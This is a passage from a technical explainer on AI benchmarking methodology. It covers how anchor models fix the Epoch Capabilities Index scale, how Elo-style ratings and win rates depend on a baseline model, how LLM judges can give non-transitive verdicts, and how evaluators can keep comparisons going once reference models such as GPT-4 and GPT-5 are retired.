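Some of the widening at the bottom probably occurs because people test old and weak models on fewer benchmarks, not because of the anchors. This explanation works less well at the top. Zhu found that the median standard error on his own capability scale fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, because developers and leaderboards test the best models most. His scale treats its anchors as exactly known, so those figures mainly reflect how well each model is measured on its own. On Epoch AI's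 index, uncertainty instead grows above 150, which suggests that distance from the anchors contributes to the widening there, although the two scales use different data and methods.

GPT-4o is only 1.2 points from Sonnet, yet its interval is nearly three times as wide as GPT-5.1's, and Sonnet itself may be the reason. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 come from four different developers. All score within about a point of Sonnet, and their intervals all extend more than 4 points down but less than 2 points up. If some of the resampled data sets gave Sonnet an unusually high raw score, they would lower all four models' scores together and produce these lopsided intervals. Sonnet's position therefore seems less certain than GPT-5's, even though the index lists both without an interval.

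How much an error in GPT-5's position matters depends on the claim. The error stretches or shrinks every distance from Sonnet by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the other models and hardly affects the gap between models with similar scores. If GPT-5 turned out to be one point better, the 1.4 points between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would shrink by less than a tenth of a point. But Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 would shrink from 12.5 points to 10.9, and that 1.6-point difference is more than a month of progress at 14 points a year.

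### Changing which model is the anchor

Epoch AI's *FAQ* names the lower anchor simply as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", a name that the October 2024 version shares. If that version, which scores 134.29, were at 130 instead, the distance between the anchors would be 15.71 of the present points. Each new point would be smaller, and all distances would grow by 27%:

$$\text{new score}=130+20\times\frac{\text{old score}-134.29}{15.71}$$

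GPT-4 would fall from 126.2 to 119.7, and the June version of Sonnet would fall to 124.5. A model at 167, about where the trend line puts the frontier in mid-October 2026, would rise to 171.6. Progress at the frontier would appear to speed up from 14 to almost 18 points a year, even though no model had changed.

Anyone who knows about such a switch can reverse it exactly with the conversion formula. An error in an anchor's estimated position is more serious because nobody knows its size. But an unnoticed switch can do as much harm, since readers may compare scores from before and after it.

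The upper anchor has a similar ambiguity. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the index now uses whichever effort level scored best. If this change raised GPT-5 by two points on the old scale, for example, a model that scored 170 with the old anchor would score 166.4 with the new one.

Two indices can also share both anchors but score other models differently. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* presents an independently calculated index that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150. Its other scores differ from Epoch AI's because it uses more benchmarks but leaves out eight that people find easy, treats each effort setting as a separate model, and includes human test results. A score of 160 on one index is therefore not interchangeable with 160 on the other, even though the anchors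 match.

### Benchmarks as anchors

An index can also use a benchmark as its anchor. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. One benchmark is enough because its difficulty fixes the origin and its slope fixes the unit. Each model's raw score then translates directly into a predicted accuracy on WinoGrande, which is 83% for GPT-4 (a score of 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (2.65).

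Anyone with a copy of a benchmark's questions can keep using it, which is an important practical advantage over a hosted model. But old benchmarks are far below current models on a capability scale. On Epoch AI's published scale, WinoGrande's difficulty would be about 87, or 63 points below GPT-5. A 10% error in WinoGrande's slope relative to the other benchmarks would change GPT-5's distance from WinoGrande by about 0.27 raw units, equal to half a year of progress at the frontier. Converting the raw scores to a scale with two model anchors removes this error, because the error changes the distance between the anchors by the same 10%.

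Ho and colleagues checked the robustness of their results by replacing WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the anchor, and found that estimated capabilities and difficulties changed very little. They also considered fixing two models instead, as the index does. In theory, the scores should match exactly once the scales are aligned, because a new anchor changes only the origin and the unit. The small remaining differences probably arise because the fitting procedure mildly penalizes large values, so its results depend slightly on where the zero is. The check doesn't test whether WinoGrande's own data are sound, because those data stay in the fit whichever benchmark is the anchor.

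Anchors are harder to choose when an analyst wants to compare two fits. Ho and colleagues tested whether models do better on benchmarks that at least one major developer reports publicly. They estimated capabilities once from those benchmarks and once from the rest, and the two sets of scores were comparable only if both fits included the same anchor benchmark. But any shared anchor belongs to one of the two groups, which weakens the contrast. They repeated the comparison with about 20 anchors from both groups and averaged the results. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to 2.9 points on the index, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

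Zhu fixes the origin and unit of the capability scale behind his price index with GPQA Diamond, but uses ten anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. A benchmark qualifies if it has at least ten results on each side of 1 July 2024 and later models' scores on it have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. He first estimates the difficulties and slopes of these ten benchmarks alone, using the 480 models that have results on them. He then holds those values fixed and estimates everything else, for 782 models in all.

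The two stages prevent a new benchmark with few results from distorting the whole scale. Epoch AI's joint fit lacks this protection, and its two anchor models can't provide it because they determine only where the scale starts and how large its points are. However, in Zhu's method any defect in the ten anchor benchmarks affects every other estimate. Model developers had reported 40% of the scores on these benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks he could test behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with questions having leaked into training data, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

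Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the estimated fall in prices, because it changed the distances between models. With all ten anchors, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much, and without the six it cost about 1.6 times as much (taking the capability estimates as exact). A linear change of origin and unit can't explain this difference, because the figures are already in standard deviations. An index's maintainers therefore need to check which benchmarks connect its old and new models, as well as which models are at 130 and 150.

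### What makes a good anchor model

An anchor should have results on many benchmarks, since an error in its estimated capability affects every other score. Most of those results should be far from 0% and 100%, because a model that scores near either could be almost any distance below or above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Four may be enough for an ordinary model, but an anchor needs more. However, the index's best-score rule favours models that people test often. If this inflates GPT-5's position, it lowers the scores of the models above it.

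The two anchors should also be far apart, because a one-point error is 10% of a 10-point distance but only 5% of a 20-point distance. But they can be too far apart, because the best evidence about the distance comes from benchmarks on which both anchors have middling scores. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and midway in difficulty between the two anchors, Sonnet and GPT-5 would score 11% and 89%, while Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, which are 32.5 points apart, would score 3% and 97%. With the wider pair, the index would have to rely on shallower benchmarks like WeirdML, or on a chain of intermediate models.

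Finally, the anchors should be close to the models that people want to compare, preferably with one on each side. The next table applies the earlier rule to three possible pairs of anchors. It shows how much error each pair would contribute to three scores if each anchor had an independent error of one point. Scores and errors are in present ECI points.

| Anchor pair | GPT-4 (126.2) | A model at 140 | A model at 167 |
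|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and GPT-5 (present pair) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The present pair suited the index well in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 was the highest-scoring model, Sonnet had led the non-reasoning models a year earlier, and most models of interest scored between them or a little below. By September 2026, about 40 models scored above GPT-5, and their scores depend on extending the scale beyond its upper anchor. If the trend continues, the frontier will be as far above GPT-5 at the end of 2026 as GPT-5 is above Sonnet. The pair still works well for answering questions about GPT-4, dating when open-weight models caught up with older closed ones, and ranking models at any level. It works less well for measuring how many points the frontier has gained since GPT-5.

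Moving both anchors up would be a mistake for an index that people also use to look back at GPT-4. Keeping Sonnet and replacing GPT-5 with Claude Fable 5 looks better in the table, but the comparison assumes that Fable 5's position is as certain as GPT-5's. If Fable 5's error were more than about 1.8 times GPT-5's, the new pair would be worse than the present one even at 167. A recent model has had less time to accumulate results, so it makes sense to wait before using one as an anchor. The new anchor could keep its latest estimated score, such as 162.5, instead of getting a round number, so that existing scores don't change on the day of the switch.

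An anchor could also be a group of models. The index could fix the average position of four models near 130 and of four near 150. If their errors were independent and equally large, averaging would halve the error at each end, and it would matter less if a provider withdrew one model. But the scale would lose the simplicity of two names that people recognise.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes keeping the present pair as a "rough plan", and Epoch AI has not ruled out changing it. Readers who care mainly about the frontier can already choose their own anchors, because the conversion formula works for any two models on the list. They can calculate new scores from the published ones, but they need the individual draws to calculate new intervals, because the published intervals describe each model's position only relative to Sonnet and GPT-5.

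## Fixing a rating or win rate to one baseline model

An index like Epoch AI's needs two anchor models because its formula sets neither the zero point nor the size of a unit. A rating based on head-to-head contests needs only one because its formula already sets the size of a unit. A win rate against one baseline model is a percentage and needs no anchor model, but it depends much more on which baseline the evaluator chooses.

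### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena rates models with a formula that chess players know as Elo and statisticians as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

R is a model's rating. The 10 and the 400 are conventions that together define the unit, and they are the default settings in the Chatbot Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The formula contains only the difference between two ratings, so votes can't determine whether the average model should have 1,000 points or 5,000, and someone has to choose one number.

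The usual solution is to give one model a fixed rating. The code for one leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, estimates all the ratings, then shifts them all by the same amount so that the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 1,000. If the estimate for that snapshot were 1,040, every model would lose 40 points.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, does the same in GDPval-AA v2.1, a test of 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. Models produce files such as documents and drawings, and a panel of language models compares them in pairs. The leaderboard in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort as the anchor, with a rating of 1,600. The table shows the effect of setting the anchor's rating to 1,000 instead. The win rates are calculated with the usual 400-point convention.

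| Model (maximum effort) | Anchor at 1,600 | Anchor at 1,000 | Expected win rate of Claude Opus 5.5 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,266 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | 1,257 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,730 | 1,130 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,600 | 1,000 | 82% |

Every rating falls by 600 points, but the gaps and win rates stay the same. An error in the anchor's estimated strength also shifts every other model's rating by an equal amount. If there are two anchors, an error in one of them also stretches or shrinks the gaps.

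Readers still need to know exactly which model is the anchor. The same leaderboard lists a second DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled 1017 and released in October 2026, with a rating of 1,746. If Artificial Analysis fixed that version at 1,600, every rating would drop by 146 points, and someone comparing old and new ratings might think Claude Opus 5.5 had become worse.

The anchor can also be human work. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a third-party account, the June 2026 version put human experts' work at about 1,000, so a rating above that meant judges preferred the model's work to the experts' more often than not. This gives the anchor's rating a meaning, and no provider can update or withdraw a saved set of human work.

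### When the anchor's number and the formula matter

The number assigned to an anchor affects scores when an index combines ratings with percentages. For another test, AA-Briefcase v1.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000, converts each rating R to (R − 500) ÷ 2,000, and gives the result a weight of 15% in the company's composite index. GPT-5.5 therefore scores 25% on this part of the index. Fixing it at 1,100 without changing the conversion would raise most models by 5 percentage points on the test and by 0.75 points on the whole index.

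The size of a rating point depends on the formula used to calculate the ratings. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase differs from version 1 only in how Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings. It uses a Crowd-BT model, which allows for judges who sometimes choose the weaker submission. Under the ordinary formula, a model that wins 74% of its comparisons with another leads by 182 points. But if judges mistakenly reverse one verdict in ten, its true win rate is 80% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74) and its lead is 241 points. Artificial Analysis reports that the change shifted the scores but largely preserved the order of the models.

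Points on two leaderboards aren't interchangeable even if both use the same formula. Suppose a model wins 82% of the time on hard requests, a lead of 263 points. If half the requests are so easy that voters choose at random, it wins 66% overall and its lead shrinks to 115 points.

The formula also assumes that each model stays the same. Chatbot Arena originally updated ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes affected the result. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced a switch to fitting all the votes at once, which gave more stable ratings. The site, now called Arena, justified the switch on the grounds that most models don't change, though hosted ones may. If a hosted model changes under the same name, its rating becomes an average of two systems.

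### Win rates and the strength of the baseline

Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so many benchmarks compare each model only with one baseline. Stanford's AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and for each one a judge model picks the better of the baseline's answer and the tested model's answer. In the original version, described on Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it with the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo.

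A weak baseline makes strong models hard to tell apart, because they all beat it nearly every time. Suppose models A and B are rated 1,600 and 1,700. The table shows their expected win rates against three baselines, and the gap between the two rates in standard errors for a test with 805 prompts (assuming independent results and no ties).

| Baseline's rating | A wins | B wins | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
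|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1.3 points | 1.7 |
| 1,650 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 14.3 points | 5.8 |
| 1,900 | 15.1% | 24.0% | 8.9 points | 4.5 |

B is equally far ahead of A in every row, but with the weakest baseline the test could easily miss the difference. A baseline that is much too strong causes the same problem, since both models lose to it nearly every time.

Version 0.1 of Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical prompts and uses the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 as its baseline, which Arena described as strong. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives this snapshot no margin of error because it is the fixed point for the other scores. Version 2.0 has 500 technical prompts and 250 creative ones. Its baseline appears to be o3-mini, which Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published results, lists at exactly 50%, the score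 a baseline gets against itself.

A change of baseline can make a benchmark look harder. *JudgeArena* (2026) reports that version 2.0 was the hardest English benchmark for every open model it evaluated. In a win-rate benchmark, a low score can come from difficult prompts, a strong baseline model or both.

Researchers also change the baseline without changing the benchmark's name. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports results on "AlpacaEval 2" against the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was "GPT-4o-latest", apparently an alias, so its verdicts might change even if the baseline stayed the same. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) also replaces the baseline, using GPT-4o and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 as separate opponents, but warns against comparing its win rates with those on the public leaderboard or in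 other papers. A win rate is incomplete without the names of the baseline and the judge.

### When judgments are not transitive

Ranking models by their win rates against a baseline assumes that the judgments are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A also beats B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

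When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models of clearly different strength, its verdicts were inconsistent on 4% of instructions, compared with 8.5% for three similar models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% in every case, and the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when order made no difference, so order was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its bias towards one position but produced more inconsistent verdicts.

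Most of these inconsistencies cancelled out over the 805 instructions, and Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle on average. But the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should be interchangeable as baselines. Yet GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo beat it 72%, so Claude 3 Opus would score 32% against the first baseline and 28% against the second.

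To see how much this affects rankings, Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists. These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. When two adjacent models swap places, both count as having moved, and with 805 instructions some closely matched models would swap by chance even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

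A better judge would not entirely remove the dependence on the baseline. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for prose, and the judge always picks the better answer. Model A's answers deserve 9 out of 10 for code and 3 for prose, and model B's deserve 6 for both. Against a baseline that deserves 8 for code and 2 for prose, A wins every time and B wins only on prose, so A leads by 100% to 50%. Against a baseline that deserves 5 for both, B leads by 100% to 50%. A and B tie when compared directly. A model's win rate against a single baseline can therefore be higher because the model is strong where that baseline is weak.

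Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into ratings. They compared the ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena, after correcting for judges' preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's ranking differed from the human one on the order of 17 of the 190 pairs of models, and the round-robin ranking differed on 13. They also devised a method that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. With this method, adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes about 7 match-ups instead of 99, with nearly the same accuracy.

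Other research suggests that a single baseline is often good enough. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that most strong judges ranked models about as well when each model was compared only with the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 as when all pairs were compared. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most inconsistency often matter least for the ranking. This fits the finding that GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent on models of similar strength, whose order matters little to most readers.

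### How to choose a baseline

The largest experiment on choosing a baseline suggests that models in the middle of the range work best. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had each of five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons. They then checked how closely the ranking from each baseline alone matched the ranking from all pairs. The table gives results for five baselines with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It converts the paper's rank correlations into the number of model pairs, out of 231, that the two rankings put in a different order.

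| Baseline | Pairs in a different order | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 56.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 21 | 45.5% |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline with all five judges. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the other models. Llama 4 Maverick was also a poor baseline, because most models beat it, though it was a better baseline than average with two of the other four judges. The last column shows how often two models got different verdicts against the baseline on the same prompt, averaged over all pairs.

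These percentages determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Detecting this difference takes 617 such prompts, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline, and about 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750, too few to separate close competitors reliably even if its baseline is indeed o3-mini, the most informative of the 22 models.

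AlpacaEval's own baseline did poorly in a smaller replication with 11 models. When the baseline was the GPT-4 Turbo preview, apparently the same snapshot that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses, 6 of the 55 model pairs came out in a different order from the full comparison. Only one pair did with Mixtral 8x22B as the baseline, and 11 did with the much weaker Falcon 40B.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The correlation with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when all pairs were used. This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

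Avoiding a bad baseline seems more important than finding the best one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs had a correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking. Rankings from single baselines averaged 0.480 at about a tenth of the cost, but the ranking with o3 as the baseline had a correlation of only 0.324. Adding more baselines to a randomly chosen one also helped, but less than not starting with the strongest model.

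The paper recommends comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models, since that takes no more comparisons than using an outside baseline. When a new training method competes with one established method, the evaluator can compare just those two. For a full leaderboard, the paper recommends choosing a middling model as the baseline and trying it on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

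Whether a baseline is middling depends on which models it is compared with. As models improve, a baseline that was once in the middle becomes too weak, and the evaluator has to replace it. Changing a rating scale's anchor leaves the gaps between models the same, but comparing win rates against different baselines requires a conversion that assumes transitivity. For example, if a model beats the old baseline 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and the new baseline beats the old one 80% of the time (4 to 1), the model's odds against the new baseline should be 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1, a win rate of about 69%.

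In the example from Xu and colleagues, this method predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, four points below the actual figure. The conversion also magnifies errors when the old baseline is very weak. A win rate of 97% against the old baseline converts to 89%, but 96% converts to 86% and 98% to 92%. It is more reliable to have the judge compare the older models' saved answers with the new baseline's answers to the same prompts, which doesn't require running the older models again.

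## What to do when the reference model is retired

An evaluator can choose when to replace a baseline that has become too weak, but the provider decides when a hosted model stops running. Of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, only GPT-5 was still available from its maker in November 2026, and OpenAI planned to shut it down that December.

### Which reference models are still available

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and they apply to the companies' own APIs.

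| Model | API identifier | Shutdown | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | 28 October 2025 | 16 |
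| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 |

OpenAI announced the two October 2026 shutdowns in advance, and neither snapshot is on the list of upcoming shutdowns that it published in November. Its announcements need careful reading. One email also listed gpt-4-1106-preview among the October shutdowns, but a developer pointed out in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that OpenAI had already shut that model down in March. "Deprecated" can also be misleading, because a deprecated model on OpenAI's API still works until its shutdown date.

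Withdrawing a model from a chat product is separate from retiring it from the API. GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI (2026) announced no change to the API at that time. Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Evaluators are little affected, since they can still use the API to fix the snapshot and settings and send thousands of questions. Ordinary users, however, can no longer try GPT-5 to remind themselves what it was like, which weakens one of the reasons for using it as a named reference point.

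OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. GPT-5 got exactly six months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76 days. But OpenAI seems to have fallen short of its own rule with GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, which it will remove from the API on 14 January 2027 after only three months' notice.

Other hosts may retire a model earlier or later than its maker does. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* gave 6 June 2025 as the end date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's API kept it for more than nine months after that. Amazon and Google set their own dates for Claude models, so it is worth checking their clouds before treating a Claude model as lost.

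Retirement dates can also change after they are announced. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave June 2024 as the planned end of access to the March 2023 snapshot, but access ended 21 months later than that. Anthropic's *Release Notes* first gave 22 October 2025 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six days before the final date. Both changes happened to give evaluators more time, but it is safer to plan around the first announced date.

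### What happens to a retired model's position

When a model is retired, its old results remain, but outsiders can no longer run new tests to fill gaps in its record. Missing evaluations of the original GPT-4, for example, complicated Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-5. The anchors of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have the same problem. They were available from their makers at the same time for only 82 days, from 7 August to 28 October 2025, so few newer benchmarks can measure the distance between them directly.

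The old tests also become less useful as newer models score close to 100% on them. Suppose a retired model answered 50% of the questions correctly on a test with a slope of 0.1, and a new model answers 98% correctly. The log-odds of these scores are 0 and 3.9, so the new model is about 39 points ahead. With 850 questions, the standard error of that gap is 2.5 points.

Mistakes in the test cause a larger error. If 1% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, the new model's success rate on the sound questions is 99%, not 98%. Its odds of success double from 49:1 to 98:1, and the gap grows by almost 7 points, or half a year of progress at 14 points a year. Adding more questions of the same quality would not correct this error.

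### Linking through intermediate models

An evaluator can avoid comparing such distant models directly by using other models as links. Suppose the retired model and model A took one test, A and B took a newer one, B and C a third, and C and the new model a fourth. Adding the four measured gaps gives the distance from the retired model to the new one. If the links have independent errors, the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

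$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2}=\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$$

Here each link has a standard error of 1 point. The 90% interval for the total is plus or minus 3.3 points, so its full width equals nearly six months of frontier progress.

A one-point standard error is realistic for a test of about 850 questions with a slope of 0.1 if the two models are 10 points apart and the test's difficulty is midway between them. The chain is then slightly more precise than the direct comparison, although it uses four times as many questions. Its main advantage is that every score is between about 38% and 62%. If 1% of the questions on all four tests had wrong answers marked as correct, the total would change by less than half a point.

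Errors in the same direction add up faster than independent ones. For example, newer models may have seen some of a test's questions in their training data. If this exaggerates each gap by half a point, it exaggerates the total by 2 points over four links and by 8 over sixteen. Independent one-point errors would grow only from 2 points to 4. Epoch AI's joint fit combines many overlapping chains, which reduces the random error but not a bias the chains share.

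The same arithmetic applies to ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, gives a formula for the standard error of a rating based on votes between evenly matched models. The error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. A chain of four such links would have a standard error of about 13 points.

### Models removed from a leaderboard

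A leaderboard can stop testing a model even while its provider still offers it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 47 models that Chatbot Arena's public code listed as retired, and another 205 that Arena had almost stopped using in contests without announcing it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the study as putting the total number of public models at 243. Of the open-weight models, 87.8% were retired or inactive, compared with 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The study emphasises this difference, but most models of every kind were affected.

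Removing a model from Arena matters because the prompts people submit change over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed early has votes only on the older mix of prompts.

The study simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 contests were mostly on task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards task 2. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on task 1 but only a 20% chance on task 2, which would put B 382 rating points ahead of D on task 1 and 241 points behind on task 2. When D left after the first phase, A and D finished too low and B and C too high, compared with the final ranking when D stayed throughout.

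A second simulation ran 2,000 contests among seven models with known strengths. The ratings put the models in the right order when any two could meet, but misplaced four of the seven when the simulation restricted the pairings. If no model in one group has met any model in another, the votes can't show how far apart the two groups are.

These simulations show that removals can distort a ranking, but not how much they have distorted Arena's. The first uses win rates that reverse almost completely between tasks, and real models' win rates probably change less. It also treats the ranking over both phases as the true one, but someone who wants to know how GPT-4 compared with its rivals on the prompts of 2023 may prefer the old votes.

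LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the study's other claims but does not address these simulations. In it, the site's operators promised to explain more clearly how they retire models and to mark the retired ones. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* refers to a public list of retired models. Arena may remove a model because its provider has withdrawn it, because a newer one in the same series exists, or because several providers offer cheaper and better ones. According to the policy, reweighting the votes keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but it can't supply votes on current prompts for a retired model.

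*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes instead retiring the lowest-ranked 30% of models in each of three groups (open-source, open-weight and proprietary) once the ratings have settled. This would treat the groups more evenly, but it would be a poor way to preserve reference models, because old ones like GPT-4 are the most likely to be in the bottom 30%. A leaderboard meant to compare models across years should exempt a few reference models for as long as they are available.

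### Testing the replacement before the shutdown

During the notice period, an evaluator can run the outgoing reference model and its replacement on the same new benchmarks. OpenAI advises customers to run a similar comparison on their own requests before switching models. If each benchmark measures the gap between the two models with a standard error of 1 point, averaging ten benchmarks with independent errors reduces it to about 0.3 points (1 ÷ √10). Four replacements in a row would then give a total standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 2 points for the chain described earlier.

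The evaluator has to pay for twenty sets of results at each replacement and may have only 60 days to collect them. For GPT-5, the last day to collect them through OpenAI's ordinary API is 11 December 2026. Collecting these results seems the best use of the time before a shutdown, since nobody can make up for a missed overlap later.

### Saving the model's answers

Some comparisons need only a reference model's answers. OpenAI removed the baseline models for Arena-Hard 0.1 and AlpacaEval 2.0 from its API on 26 March 2026, but researchers can still use the benchmarks if they have the baselines' saved answers to the fixed prompts. The judge model has to evaluate every new answer, so when it is retired, researchers must switch to another judge even if they still have the baseline's answers.

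Full records of how a model solved each problem may remain useful after a test is saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a judge model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy problems, one from an older reference model and one from a newer model. The paper then used the verdicts to predict the newer models' capabilities on harder problems. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline, but the baseline was weak because it predicted that every new model would have the average capability of the reference models.

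The method was also unreliable when AI changed most. Judges working with reference models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple baseline in four of ten tests on different periods. The method also depends on seeing a model's reasoning. Hiding that reasoning made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, and providers of closed models often don't reveal it. Saved answers from GPT-5 may therefore be less informative than those from an open model. They are still worth saving, because storage is cheap and nobody can produce them after the shutdown.

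### Using open-weight models, panels and renewed sets

An open-weight reference model can't be retired for anyone who keeps a copy. Llama 3.1-405B is a possible substitute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring one point lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is uncertain by several points, so it is better to use Llama's own estimated score than to treat the two models as equal, which would add that uncertainty to every comparison. Llama is also expensive to run because of its size, and fewer readers have a sense of what it can do.

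A panel of reference models is less vulnerable than a single model to the withdrawal of any one. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) measure the difficulty of test questions by having nine models attempt each question 40 times. To assess a new model, they hold those difficulties fixed and estimate only its ability. If the new model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, a search program generates questions that the model passes about half the time, and the panel attempts those as well.

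The panel therefore has to remain available, so at least some of its members should have open weights. It also needs models of roughly the right ability. On a question that a new model passes half the time, a panel member 3 log-odds units weaker would pass about 5% of the time, or twice in 40 attempts. Estimating the question's difficulty from those attempts would give a standard error of 0.74 units, compared with 0.32 for a member that passed half the time. Running nine models 40 times each is also expensive.

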